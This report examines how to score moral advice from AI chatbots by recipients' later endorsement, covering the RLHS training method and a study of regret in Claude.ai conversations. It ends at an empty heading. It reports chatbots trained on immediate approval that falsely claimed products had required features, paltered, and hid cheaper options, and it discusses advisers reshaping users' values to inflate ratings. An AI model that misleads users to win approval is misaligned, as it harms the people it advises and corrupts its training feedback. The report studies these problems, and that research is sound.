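# Scoring Moral Advice by Whether Recipients Still Endorse It Afterwards

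## What it means to score moral advice by later approval

Moral advice is guidance about what someone ought to do when other people's interests or rights are at stake. People get it from friends, clergy, newspaper columnists and now chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to write from very large collections of text. Comparing these advisers, or training a chatbot to advise well, requires a way to grade their advice. One way is to wait until the consequences are known and then ask the recipient to judge the advice. A hindsight endorsement is a recipient's judgement, made at that point, that the advice was right to give or to follow. An adviser's hindsight score is the share of recipients who endorse the advice at a stated later time, or their average rating of it.

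Suppose a bookkeeper at a building firm finds invoices from a supplier that does not exist. A colleague and friend of hers has been moving the payments into his own account. She asks an adviser whether to report him, and the adviser tells her to take the invoices to the firm's auditor.

The quickest grade is immediate approval, a rating of the advice before anything has come of it. The bookkeeper, or a stranger who reads the exchange, gives the reply six points out of seven. They can judge only how clear, kind and well argued the reply is. Expert opinion takes longer. Three ethicists read her question. Two agree with the adviser, and the third thinks she owed her friend a chance to confess and repay the money first. Hindsight endorsement requires going back to the bookkeeper, say after a year. By then the firm has dismissed her colleague and recovered half the money, and two people in the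 office no longer speak to her. She says the advice was right, but she might have said the opposite, and no one could have predicted her answer from the six points or the ethicists' vote.

### How researchers grade AI moral advice now

Most published tests of AI moral advice end once the model has answered. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. All but one grade the model's verdict on a case, and 52 compare its judgements with a reference answer from crowd workers, experts or some other source. Twenty-seven grade the quality of the reasoning. Seven use some form of Moral Turing Test, in which judges compare human and machine answers without knowing their source. None of the metrics the survey describes involves following up later with people who took the advice.

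It is awkward to grade advice by its verdict on who is to blame. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) sorts replies by whether they blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither. A reply that offers advice without blaming or clearing anyone goes into a fifth, residual class. A reply such as "Take the invoices to the auditor" could easily end up there.

Consistency, which 28 of the surveyed papers measure, is a weak substitute for correctness. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model rewarded for the quality of its moral arguments committed to verdicts more readily and more stably. But it also accepted the user's framing more often, and its accuracy fell on a benchmark that accepts only one reference moral per fable. Some tests include consequences, but only as written descriptions. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) has models predict the consequences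 of each available action in an invented case, in at most two sentences.

The studies closest to ordinary advice-giving rely on immediate approval. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and compared his answers with those of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Their 187 participants included MBA students and a panel of academics and clergy. Those who rated single answers for usefulness on a seven-point scale showed no detectable preference for either source. Those who saw both answers together picked the AI's in 57% of choices. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants, "Put yourself into the shoes of the reader who submitted this question." The raters did not include the readers who had submitted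 the questions and could have reported what came of the advice.

Danica Dillion and colleagues got a stronger result with the same method. As The Decoder reported, 900 people rated advice on fifty dilemmas from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and found it more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected, in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, that an evaluator reading quickly may have trouble accepting an answer Appiah had thought about at length. The ratings may also reflect style. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations by humans and GPT-4 without knowing which were which. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes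 GPT-4's advantage to its wording. Meincke and colleagues tried to hold style constant by showing GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing. This removes one difference between the two advisers, but the raters are still judging only the written text.

### The missing answer key

A better panel or a slower reader would help only if somebody knew the correct answers, and Snoswell and colleagues doubt that anyone does. They argue that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, and that different ways of pooling their judgements yield different "ground truths" with no principled way to choose among them. They propose grading a model on whether its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons for them, whether it is consistent, and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

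The philosopher Sarah McGrath has described the difficulty in terms of track records. A weather forecaster has one because we can check whether it rained. In a 2008 paper quoted in Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), McGrath wrote that experts are easiest to identify where we have an independent check, "one not itself subject to significant controversy", on who is getting things right. She said we have no such check for moral expertise. Two ethicists who disagree about the bookkeeper's case will probably also disagree about the cases one would use to test them.

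McGrath's later paper, *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), argues that moral realists need to explain our reluctance to defer on moral questions. If there are moral facts, and some of them are far from obvious, some people should be better than others at finding them, and taking their word should be as ordinary as taking a geographer's word on where a city lies. Yet it seems odd to believe that eating meat is permissible just because an expert said so. McGrath suggests that this is because we want people to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and deference alone does not supply those reasons. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* (Davia and Palmira, 2015) replies that the puzzling cases contain no expert, because two people who are equally well informed and equally clear-headed are peers, and deferring wholly to a peer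 is unreasonable on any subject. If McGrath is right about reasons, it matters whether the bookkeeper ever understood why she should report the fraud, and a bare yes from her does not show that.

Later approval might be the missing check. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers behind the GPT-4 comparison, told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its ethical advice is good. An adviser has much less influence over whether the firm recovers its money or the office turns against the bookkeeper. By then she has also learned things that no panel knew. The idea is practical too, since researchers can collect endorsements as numbers at scale, and they have already used a version of it to train language models on non-moral advice.

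However, it falls short of McGrath's standard, because the bookkeeper's yes is itself a moral judgement, open to the same dispute as the advice, whereas rain is an independent check on a forecast. We can still discount some answers. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) points out that we can have grounds to suspect a particular judge even without an independent check. He notes that McGrath herself conceded this about slavery, where the abolitionists had good reason to think that money had skewed their opponents' moral judgement. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeper's endorsement should count for less if she has since been given her dismissed colleague's better-paid job.

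### Evidence of rightness, or part of it

How much an endorsement can establish depends on what makes moral claims true. Singh defines moral realism as the view that moral claims can be true or false, that some are true, and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes, preferences or opinions. Moral anti-realists reject at least one part of this view.

For a realist, then, hindsight endorsement is at most evidence that the advice was right. Horn, in *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism*, explains that on the realist view the basic moral standards hold regardless of the attitudes people have or would have under ideal conditions of reflection. Every recipient could endorse a piece of advice, calmly and with all the facts, and it could still be wrong. Their agreement would be a reason to think the advice right only to the extent that people in their position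 tend to notice when advice is wrong.

Some anti-realists can give endorsement a larger role. Constructivists, as Davia and Palmira describe them, hold that a moral claim is true because of what follows from an agent's practical commitments. If the answer can vary with the agent, the bookkeeper's considered approval, given from within her own commitments, may be part of what makes the advice right for her. But Christine Korsgaard's constructivism derives the same requirements for every agent, so one person's approval doesn't settle whether the advice is right. Error theorists think that no moral claim is true, so on their view endorsement can't help make advice right.

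Even a standard of careful reflection can fail when a person's community has shaped her beliefs. Linda Zagzebski holds that a person's trust in an authority can be justified if she judges that believing it is more likely to give her beliefs that survive her own conscientious reflection than working things out alone. Lackey replies that someone raised among white supremacists may find that the group's teachings survive her reflection very well, because the group supplied the beliefs she reflects with. Similarly, a bookkeeper whose workmates all regard informing as betrayal might, after a year among them, sincerely condemn good advice to report wrongdoing. Philosophers also dispute whether being glad of a choice shows that it was right, even when nobody has pressured the person who made it.

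### Five choices behind any score

A hindsight score means little unless its users specify who answers, when they answer, what question they are asked, what information they have, and what alternative they compare the advice with. Changing any of these can change the score even if the advice stays the same.

Moral advice is largely about other people, and the recipient may gain at their expense. If the adviser had told the bookkeeper to keep quiet, she might have kept her friend and her peace at work and endorsed the advice, while the owners of the firm went on losing money. A score based only on recipients' answers leaves out the views of the owners and the dismissed colleague. Evaluators could ask them too, but would then have to decide how to weigh their answers against the bookkeeper's.

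The score can depend on when the recipient is asked, because some consequences of advice appear later than others. A month after the report, the bookkeeper may have seen the investigation and the silences at lunch but none of the recovered money. After five years, the firm may have closed for unrelated reasons, and she may not remember the adviser's words well. The definition therefore includes "at a stated later time", and scores taken after different delays are not comparable without further argument.

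The same person can give different answers to "Was the advice right?", "Are you glad you reported him?" and "Do you wish you had done otherwise?", although the questions sound alike. The bookkeeper may miss her friend badly and still think that reporting him was right. Even "right to give or to follow" contains two questions. If the auditor turned out to be a partner in the fraud, the bookkeeper could reasonably say that the advice was sound given the facts available but that following it was a mistake.

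She also judges with whatever information has reached her. She knows how the office treated her, but she may not know that the auditor had already opened a file on her colleague, or that his family lost their home. Knowing where advice came from also affects how people judge it. When Meincke and colleagues showed people both answers, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were labelled, compared with 46.3% when they were not. Those judgements were immediate, but anyone who collects later ones must also decide what to disclose.

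The comparison is the easiest of the five to forget. Suppose one adviser tells people to report a fraud, another tells similar people to stay silent, and a year later 85% of each group endorse the advice they received. The score then does not distinguish reporting from silence. It may reflect a general readiness to approve of whatever one did. Each recipient takes only one course of action, so the comparison has to come from other people who received different advice or none.

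### What missing answers do to the number

Even with all five choices fixed, some recipients will ignore the advice and others will never answer the survey. Suppose 200 people are advised to report a colleague's fraud, and 120 do. A year later, 80 of those 120 reply to a survey, and 68 of them endorse the advice. Those 68 are 85% of the people who replied, 57% of those who acted on the advice, and 34% of those who received it.

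| Group in the denominator | People | Share known to endorse |
|---|---|---|
| Those who acted and replied | 80 | 85% |
| Those who acted | 120 | 57% |
| All recipients | 200 | 34% |

All three are calculated correctly. The 85% is the rate among the people who answered. Treating it as the rate among everyone who acted assumes that the 40 people who didn't answer would have responded as the others did. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. People whose employers punished them may have changed jobs and lost touch, or they may be the angriest and the first to write back.

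Even without any such assumption, the data limit what the true endorsement rate can be. Let *x* be the number of people who did not reply but would endorse the advice. The true rate among those who acted is (68 + *x*) / 120. Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 40, the rate lies between 57% (68/120) and 90% (108/120). The width of that range, 33 percentage points, is the share of people who did not reply. Surveying ten times as many recipients at the same response rate would not narrow it. If 110 of the 120 had replied, it would shrink to about 8 points.

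A gap of this size can change which adviser scores higher. Suppose 120 people acted on a second adviser's advice, all of them replied, and 90 (75%) endorsed it. Among those who replied, the first adviser leads by 85% to 75%. Among all who acted, the first adviser leads only if at least 23 of the 40 people who didn't reply would have endorsed the advice, which is unknown.

The 34% figure implicitly counts the 80 people who never acted as failures, which marks advice down for being unwelcome, as good moral advice often is. Leaving them out favours an adviser whose advice is followed only by people who were already determined to act. Some who never acted might say a year later that they should have listened, but they would be judging a course they had not lived through. If their opinions count but are all unknown, the rate of endorsement among all 200 recipients could be anywhere from 34% to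 94%.

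## Training a chatbot on simulated consequences

Simulated recipients always answer immediately, whereas real ones may need a year to find out what the advice led to, and some never answer the survey. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used simulated recipients to train chatbots on a kind of hindsight score. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a model generates the consequences of following the advice, and a rater sees them before judging the advice. The version that Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) published in Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics series, covers shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. None of this is moral advice, so the results are relevant to a case like the bookkeeper's only if the method's assumptions hold there too.

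### Why immediate approval rewards pleasing advice

RLHS is a response to a fault in the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters mark which of two replies they prefer, and training makes similar replies more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works when a rater can judge success immediately, such as by checking whether code runs. When the subject is a relationship or a hard decision, they write, ratings from a single session tend to reward agreement and smooth conversation, even when these serve the user badly later. Companies have little commercial reason to change this, because their revenue depends on users being satisfied now and coming back.

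Liang and colleagues trace the fault to the reliance on raters' predictions. Advice is useful because of what happens after someone acts on it, but a rater at the end of a conversation has to guess what will happen, largely from the conversation itself. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating either by improving the user's prospects or by making those prospects look better than they are.

In one example, a customer needs 8K resolution and wants the cheapest television that has it. Televisions A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) both qualify. Television B costs $1,010, but the chatbot's product information doesn't specify its resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate approval recommended B and said it had 8K, and the customer bought it. At that moment the customer seems to have found the required feature at the lowest price and has every reason to be pleased, so the false statement gets a high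 rating and training reinforces it.

In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later measured how common such statements had become in models from the RLHS experiments. Before RLHF, one of these models, Meta's small open model Llama-3-8B, claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted in 20.9% of cases where its information didn't show whether the product had it, and in 11.8% of cases where the feature was absent. After RLHF, it made the claim in 84.5% and 67.9% of those cases, respectively.

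RLHF weakened the link between what the model told customers and what it took to be true, so the model had not simply become confused about the products. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to estimate how probable the model took each claim to be, and compared these probabilities with what it told customers. Their index of indifference to truth is one minus the absolute correlation between the two, so it is 0 when claims follow the probabilities perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, while the share of replies with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

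The most harmful habit was paltering, ahead of making false claims. Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising an investment fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. *Machine Bullshit* estimated how much each kind of misleading talk reduced the customer's eventual utility, with the other kinds held constant. The estimated loss from paltering grew from 0.49 before RLHF to 0.89 after it. A moral adviser could also palter by telling a bookkeeper that many people who report a fraud are glad they did. That might be true and still mislead the bookkeeper, if they would have wanted to hear about the people who aren't glad.

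### From advice to training signal

RLHS gives the rater a result to look at, so that the rater no longer has to predict one. In the shopping experiments it worked like this:

1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement consults the chatbots of two online stores about three products.
2. After each conversation, the customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A world model, which is a model that predicts how things will turn out, generates the result of that choice. It might report that the television does not have 8K resolution.
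4. A rater who has seen both the conversations and the results picks the store with the more satisfactory service.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the chatbot toward the kind of reply the rater preferred.

Liang and colleagues used two algorithms for the last step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first fits a separate reward model to the rater's choices, then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

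A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the rater, so even the chatbots labelled "RLHF" learned from simulated choices rather than people's. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each chatbot, using 10,000 for training and the rest for validation. To check how closely the model's choices matched people's, they gave ten of the training scenarios to human participants, with thirty people per scenario. The model chose the same store as the majority in all ten, and its decisions about what to buy matched people's 95% of the time.

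The amount of hindsight varied. A rater with partial hindsight learns only some of the facts, typically whether the purchased item met the requirement, while a rater with oracle hindsight learns all of them, including what the other products offered.

The original idea was closer to the hindsight endorsements this report covers. An earlier workshop abstract for *RLHS* attributed the benefit to "simply delaying human feedback." Simulation was added because exposing real people to real consequences is practically and ethically difficult. It also makes the procedure fast enough for training. But a simulated customer's approval is a prediction of what a real customer would say, made by a model with no experience of owning the product.

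### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues explain why results should help by defining two ways to value the same advice. Let *r* be how well things go for the user at a given step, which depends on the state of the world, the user's action and the user's preferences. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The **hindsight value** of what happened between step *k*, when the conversation ends, and step *k* + *N* is the discounted sum

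U = Σ γ^t × r(state at t, action at t; preferences), for t from k to k + N.

The **foresight value** is the user's own expectation of that sum when the conversation ends, averaged over the states of the world the user then thinks possible. Because the chatbot has just discussed these possibilities with the user, it can raise the foresight value by changing only the user's beliefs.

The designers can also calculate an *expected* hindsight value before the result is known, by averaging over the states that are possible under the world model. The chatbot's persuasiveness should not affect this value as long as the designers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

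Suppose a television with 8K resolution is worth 1 to the customer and one without it is worth −1. The chatbot's assurances leave the customer 95% sure that television B has 8K, so its foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The product description available to the world model omits the resolution, and the model estimates a 30% chance that B has 8K. The expected hindsight value is therefore 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. If the chatbot raises the customer's confidence to 99% by being more insistent, the foresight value rises to 0.98 but the expected hindsight value stays at −0.40. The chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by steering the customer to a better television.

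The 30% may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less than one might expect, because the error doesn't depend on the chatbot's words, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to manipulate it. They say the argument holds for the same reason even if the chatbot's own model supplies the simulated results.

### Results with simulated customers

The researchers could check the ratings against true utility, their measure of what the customer actually got. A purchase that meets the requirement scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a $1,200 purchase scores 0.75 if the cheapest suitable product costs $900. Purchases that lack the required feature count as losses, so the average can fall below zero.

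Llama-2-7B, another small Meta model, had an average true utility of −0.71 when trained with PPO on immediate feedback and +0.18 when trained on partial hindsight. With DPO, the averages were −0.51 and +0.18. Simulated customers were more satisfied with the PPO chatbot trained on immediate feedback, even though it cost them money. On a rescaled measure, their ratings averaged 0.97 for that chatbot and 0.41 for the PPO chatbot trained on partial hindsight.

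A customer who always bought the cheapest suitable product would average 1, so 0.18 is still far below what good advice would achieve. However, the improvement persisted with a weaker world model. When Llama-2-7B itself generated the results instead of the 70-billion-parameter model, true utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This supports the claim that a world model can be useful without being very accurate, at least when it only has to determine whether a product has a feature.

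Liang and colleagues also publish a case in which partial hindsight failed. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot presented A as the only one that qualified, and the customer bought it. This purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, on the true utility measure. A rater who learns only that A has adjustable racks will be satisfied with the advice, because the rater doesn't find out that B has them too and costs $180 less. The researchers acknowledge that partial hindsight may still reward hiding or misstating prices.

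This problem would be worse for moral advice. A shop could show the rater the other dishwashers, but after the bookkeeper has gone to the auditor, nobody can find out whether her friend would have confessed and repaid the money if she had spoken to him first.

The researchers also tested whether the training had wider effects, using benchmarks unrelated to shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. A measure of how far its answers shifted with the user's stated preferences went from 0.685 to 0.700 with RLHF and to 0.667 with RLHS, both small changes. The test closest to a moral question asked whether particular uses of personal information were appropriate, such as a search website collecting social security numbers to prioritize its results. The model's correlation score went from 0.615 to 0.603 after RLHF and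 to 0.664 after RLHS. That is mildly encouraging, but judging a data practice described in one sentence is very different from advising someone who has to live with the result.

### Results with human shoppers

The best evidence for RLHS comes from a study in which people took over the customer's role. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people consulted a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with DPO on immediate feedback and ten consulted one trained on partial hindsight.

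Each participant saw a list of products with their features hidden and received a requirement, such as "must have 8K resolution." They could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price, and it gave answers the researchers had generated in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

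| Average result | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight-trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings are almost the same. Ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot tended to be higher when the customer had done better, while ratings of the immediate-feedback chatbot showed no significant relation to true utility. One further fact then lowered the immediate-feedback chatbot's average rating by more than a point but did not change the other's. This result is discouraging for grading advice by immediate approval, because two advisers of very different quality received nearly equal scores.

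The study's two hundred participants saw only ten scenarios between them, so the results may depend on which ten the researchers happened to draw. The consequences were also very mild. Participants spent about five minutes on the task, received $1.10, and only imagined their purchases, such as a television. They could easily express regret by returning a purchase, but someone who regrets reporting a friend has no equivalent option.

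People who decided not to buy received no new information before their second rating. This makes some sense in a shop, since they have no product to inspect. With moral advice, though, doing nothing often has the most serious consequences. If the bookkeeper had kept quiet, she would have rated the advice again under a procedure like this without learning how much more money the firm had lost.

### How far back a rater must look

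A rater can only take account of consequences that have already appeared. Liang and colleagues work out how much the rest could matter. Suppose the rater sees *N* steps beyond the conversation and never sees anything later. Each unseen step can change the comparison between two advisers by at most the full range of the reward, discounted for its distance. Adding these amounts from step *N* + 1 onwards gives a geometric series, whose sum is

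γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

The difference the rater sees between two advisers can be wrong by at most this much. The bound shrinks exponentially as *N* grows, which is the paper's formal reason for thinking hindsight helps. Immediate feedback corresponds to *N* = 0.

How quickly the bound shrinks as *N* grows depends heavily on γ. Suppose the reward range is 1 and *N* = 50. If γ is 0.9, the most that could be at stake over all time is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the bound is about 0.05, so fifty steps capture nearly all of it. If γ is 0.99, the most that could be at stake is 100 and the bound is about 60, so fifty steps could miss more than half.

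If each step in the bookkeeper's case is a week, fifty steps take us roughly to her answer a year later. With γ at 0.9, the bound is reassuring only because a consequence that arrives after a year has less than half a percent of the weight of an immediate one. Few people would accept that discount for a friend's imprisonment or a family's loss of its home. With γ at 0.99, consequences a year away keep about 60% of their weight, which seems more reasonable. But if reporting then looks better than silence by 5 points after a year, the true difference could be anywhere from 65 points in favour of reporting to 55 points in favour of silence. To make the bound as small a share of the total as it was at 0.9, we would have to wait about 534 weeks, or just over ten years.

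This is a worst case, and real consequences seldom reverse so completely. A television's resolution is also fixed by the day it arrives, so looking back after a short time is adequate for the researchers' experiments. But training on a month or a year of moral consequences could teach an adviser to prefer whatever goes well early, and the formula doesn't guarantee that this will also go well in the end.

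### Would it work for moral advice?

Part of the method would probably transfer to moral advice. In the human study, participants gave their second rating after being told whether a product met a requirement that the researchers had set, so that rating largely measured whether the chatbot had told the truth. Moral advice also contains claims that can be checked. If an adviser assures the bookkeeper that the auditor will keep her name out of the investigation, and the auditor names her at the first meeting, her later rating should fall. Training an adviser on such ratings would discourage it from making comforting promises.

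In the simulated shop, the requirement served as an answer key. The researchers could calculate true utility without asking anyone how they felt, and then show that hindsight-trained chatbots did better on it. There is no such answer key for whether she ought to report her friend. McGrath said we lack this kind of independent check for moral expertise. A team that trained a moral adviser on simulated hindsight could show that its ratings went up, but not that its advice had improved, because the team would have no equivalent of true utility. If hindsight ratings of moral advice were systematically mistaken, the experiment would look just as successful.

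**Preferences.** The theory treats the user's preferences as fixed. That is reasonable for a shopper who wants 8K resolution both before and after the visit, but moral advice often works by changing what people care about, and a later section looks at evidence of this. Suppose an adviser persuades the bookkeeper that loyalty to a friend matters more than the owners' money. She keeps quiet, the firm loses more, and she approves of the advice because she now judges the outcome by the standard the adviser taught her. Keeping the conversation out of the world model does not prevent this. Even if the world model reports the losses accurately, the rater will weigh them using values the adviser supplied. In moral cases, an adviser may therefore still be able to inflate hindsight ratings.

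**Errors.** Liang and colleagues also assume a "Boltzmann-rational" rater, who usually prefers the better outcome but sometimes errs at random, most often when the two outcomes are close in value. If one piece of advice is better by Δ, the rater prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where β measures how reliable the rater is. With β = 1 and Δ = 1, the probability is 73%. These random errors average out over many comparisons, but a bias that raters share does not. If raters also favour whichever advice left them more comfortable, and this adds 2 points to the worse option, the probability that they prefer the better advice drops to 27%. Collecting more ratings would then only make the wrong ranking look more certain. People show this kind of systematic bias when they judge decisions by their results, as a later section explains.

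A world model for the bookkeeper's case has to predict how an auditor, an employer, an angry colleague and an office full of bystanders will behave, whereas one for shopping mostly has to report a product's feature. Liang and colleagues may be right that an adviser can't manipulate such a model into making an error, but the adviser could still learn to exploit errors the model already makes. For example, reporting a fraud might go well for the person who reports it in half of real cases, while the world model predicts a good outcome nine times out of ten because it learned from too many stories with satisfying endings. Training would then produce an adviser that recommends reporting too readily, without any manipulation. Using the adviser's own model to generate the results could make this harder to notice, since both would probably share the same misconceptions.

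The check on Llama-3.1-70B as a simulated rater compared it with the majority view in ten shopping scenarios where the customer's requirement was known. On moral questions, a majority view hides the disagreement that makes grading difficult. Models also may not respond to new information as the people they imitate would. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), a study of tutoring, gave models posing as students feedback on their mistakes. Feedback that addressed the student's particular misconception changed the answers barely more than feedback about a different one. If a simulated bookkeeper reacts the same way, her revised rating may show only that she was told of a consequence, regardless of what it was.

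These experiments define true utility as utility to the customer alone. An adviser trained to maximize it would have no reason to consider the firm's owners or the colleague's family unless the user cared about them. This is easier to fix than the other problems because designers can collect ratings from everyone affected in the simulation, though they would still have to decide how to weigh them.

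Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture complex, multi-stage processes with interacting causes, and they suggest simulations that adapt as events unfold. They also propose modeling individual users, because people differ in their preferences, expertise and tolerance for risk, and the same outcome may be worth more to one user than to another. Both suggestions would help with moral advice, but the method would still lack a measure of whether the advice was right.

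### Follow-up work and proposals

As of October 2026, the research that builds directly on RLHS has come from people who worked on it, and no independent team seems to have repeated the experiments. *Machine Bullshit* shares several authors with the original paper and reused its RLHF-trained models, so it adds detail about how those models mislead people but does not independently test RLHS as a remedy.

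Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, drop the assumption that preferences are fixed. Their agents, which shop online or handle household objects, ask for clarification before acting on an ambiguous request and accept corrections afterwards. The corrections matter when preferences change. If a user who once asked for Coke now wants Sprite, an agent that is confident of the old preference won't ask, and will learn of the change only when the user complains about the wrong drink. The researchers prove that without such corrections, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of tasks. With them, and if there is no other uncertainty, an agent that updates after each error makes at most one mistake per change in preference, so a user whose taste changes three times over 1,000 drinks orders would get at most three wrong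 drinks.

For drinks, it makes sense to follow a person's latest preference. The proof places no condition on why the preference changed, and drinks hardly require one. A moral adviser built on the same principle would accept the bookkeeper's new indifference to the owners as the latest preference, even if its own advice had caused that indifference. The work therefore handles preferences that change over time well, but it doesn't establish which changes a moral adviser ought to follow.

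In their August 2026 position paper, Anderson and colleagues discuss the kind of advice that RLHS left out. They want companies to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that is optimized for long-term well-being. In that mode, users could ask for a coach who challenges them as well as an assistant who carries out requests. The paper doesn't cite RLHS, although it also proposes training on later outcomes.

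Their central example is someone who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a perfectly good answer the first time. Repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, yet no rating of a single reply would ever penalize it. Anderson and colleagues describe three signals that might, in rising order of cost:

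- Psychologists could identify features of a single reply that tend to go with better outcomes, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. These are cheap to score, but someone has to establish that they really do predict what happens later.
- A model could learn to predict from part of a conversation how it will eventually turn out, and supply that prediction as a training signal along the way. This is the nearest of the three to RLHS, and it would inherit the difficulty of predicting moral consequences.
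- Raters could compare whole courses of conversation and prefer those that end in less regret or greater clarity. This requires researchers to collect real outcomes over time.

They also propose voluntary follow-ups with users days or weeks later, at first only to evaluate the chatbot, then also to train it once researchers have validated them. This would mean waiting for real consequences, which RLHS simulates instead. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) offers early evidence that the wait would be informative, finding that real users' immediate assessments often differed from their later reflections.

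Anderson and colleagues accept much of the objection that such follow-ups would be noisy, biased and intrusive. They reply that companies already train on engagement and retention, which may also shape people's lives over the long run and which nobody audits. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks current training is neutral, but it doesn't show that the follow-ups would be accurate enough to train on. Another objection is that training for well-being would impose contested values on users. They would let users choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and overrule it, though they concede that defaults and labels could still steer people.

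Letting the user overrule the adviser protects the user, but moral advice also affects people who never used the chatbot. This problem is clearer in Anderson and colleagues' proposal than in the RLHS experiments, and they call for added constraints on harm to others. Much would depend on those constraints, because reduced regret is one of the outcomes they want to reward, and a bookkeeper who keeps quiet and never hears about the firm's losses may feel very little regret.

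## What chatbot users say after acting on the advice

Some users come back and describe what happened after they acted on a chatbot's advice, so chatbot companies don't need to simulate every consequence. For example, a user might ask for help with a message to her former partner, send it, and return an hour later to report that he has blocked her number. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for reports like this in 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer website for Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, so they were studying their own company's product.

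The researchers were studying disempowerment, by which they mean that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. People who have been led astray sometimes say so afterwards, and the researchers used such statements as evidence. Some of this evidence therefore amounts to unprompted hindsight judgements of a chatbot's advice, although the study was not designed to score advice.

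### How the classifiers looked for regret

To protect users' privacy, language models, rather than people, read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as ordinary coding work, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation for three risks: that the chatbot could give the user false beliefs, that the user was leaving moral judgements to the chatbot, and that the user was handing over decisions or actions that involve their values. When it rated a risk moderate or severe, it also checked whether the harm had happened.

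For that last check, an action counted as distorted only if there was concrete evidence that the user had done something because of the chatbot's influence. The user also had to express regret or resentment, or recognize that the action did not reflect their own judgement. A message such as "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" was enough to establish the link to the chatbot, but "I made a terrible decision last week" was not. Plans did not count, nor did regret that the user blamed on a friend's advice, and the classifier marked doubtful cases "unknown". A value judgement counted only if the user had adopted a moral view from the chatbot and later disowned it because it came from the chatbot. The rule for beliefs did not require regret. The belief had to be false, and the user had to say they were convinced of it or act on it.

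These rules leave out many people who would say the advice was wrong. Suppose the bookkeeper thinks over a chatbot's advice for a week, reports her friend, and later tells the chatbot she wishes she had kept quiet. She is judging the advice wrong in hindsight, but the rules exclude her because she weighed it and chose deliberately. They do include people who regret relying on the chatbot at all, whatever it advised. The count is therefore closer to a measure of regret at giving up one's own judgement than to a hindsight score.

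Sharma and colleagues found distorted actions in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270. They found false beliefs that users had adopted, and in some cases acted on, in 0.048%, or about 720. They detected no distorted value judgements.

It is hard to say how accurate these counts are. Opus 4.5's ratings of risk and related factors in 50 conversations matched a person's ratings exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The researchers tested the check for actual harm much less thoroughly, adjusting its instructions until its answers matched their own judgement on a handful of known cases. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have raised many in so much data. That is a fair point, but we still don't know how many real cases the classifier missed. For value judgements, they could not find any positive cases to test it on.

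### Regretted messages and lasting beliefs

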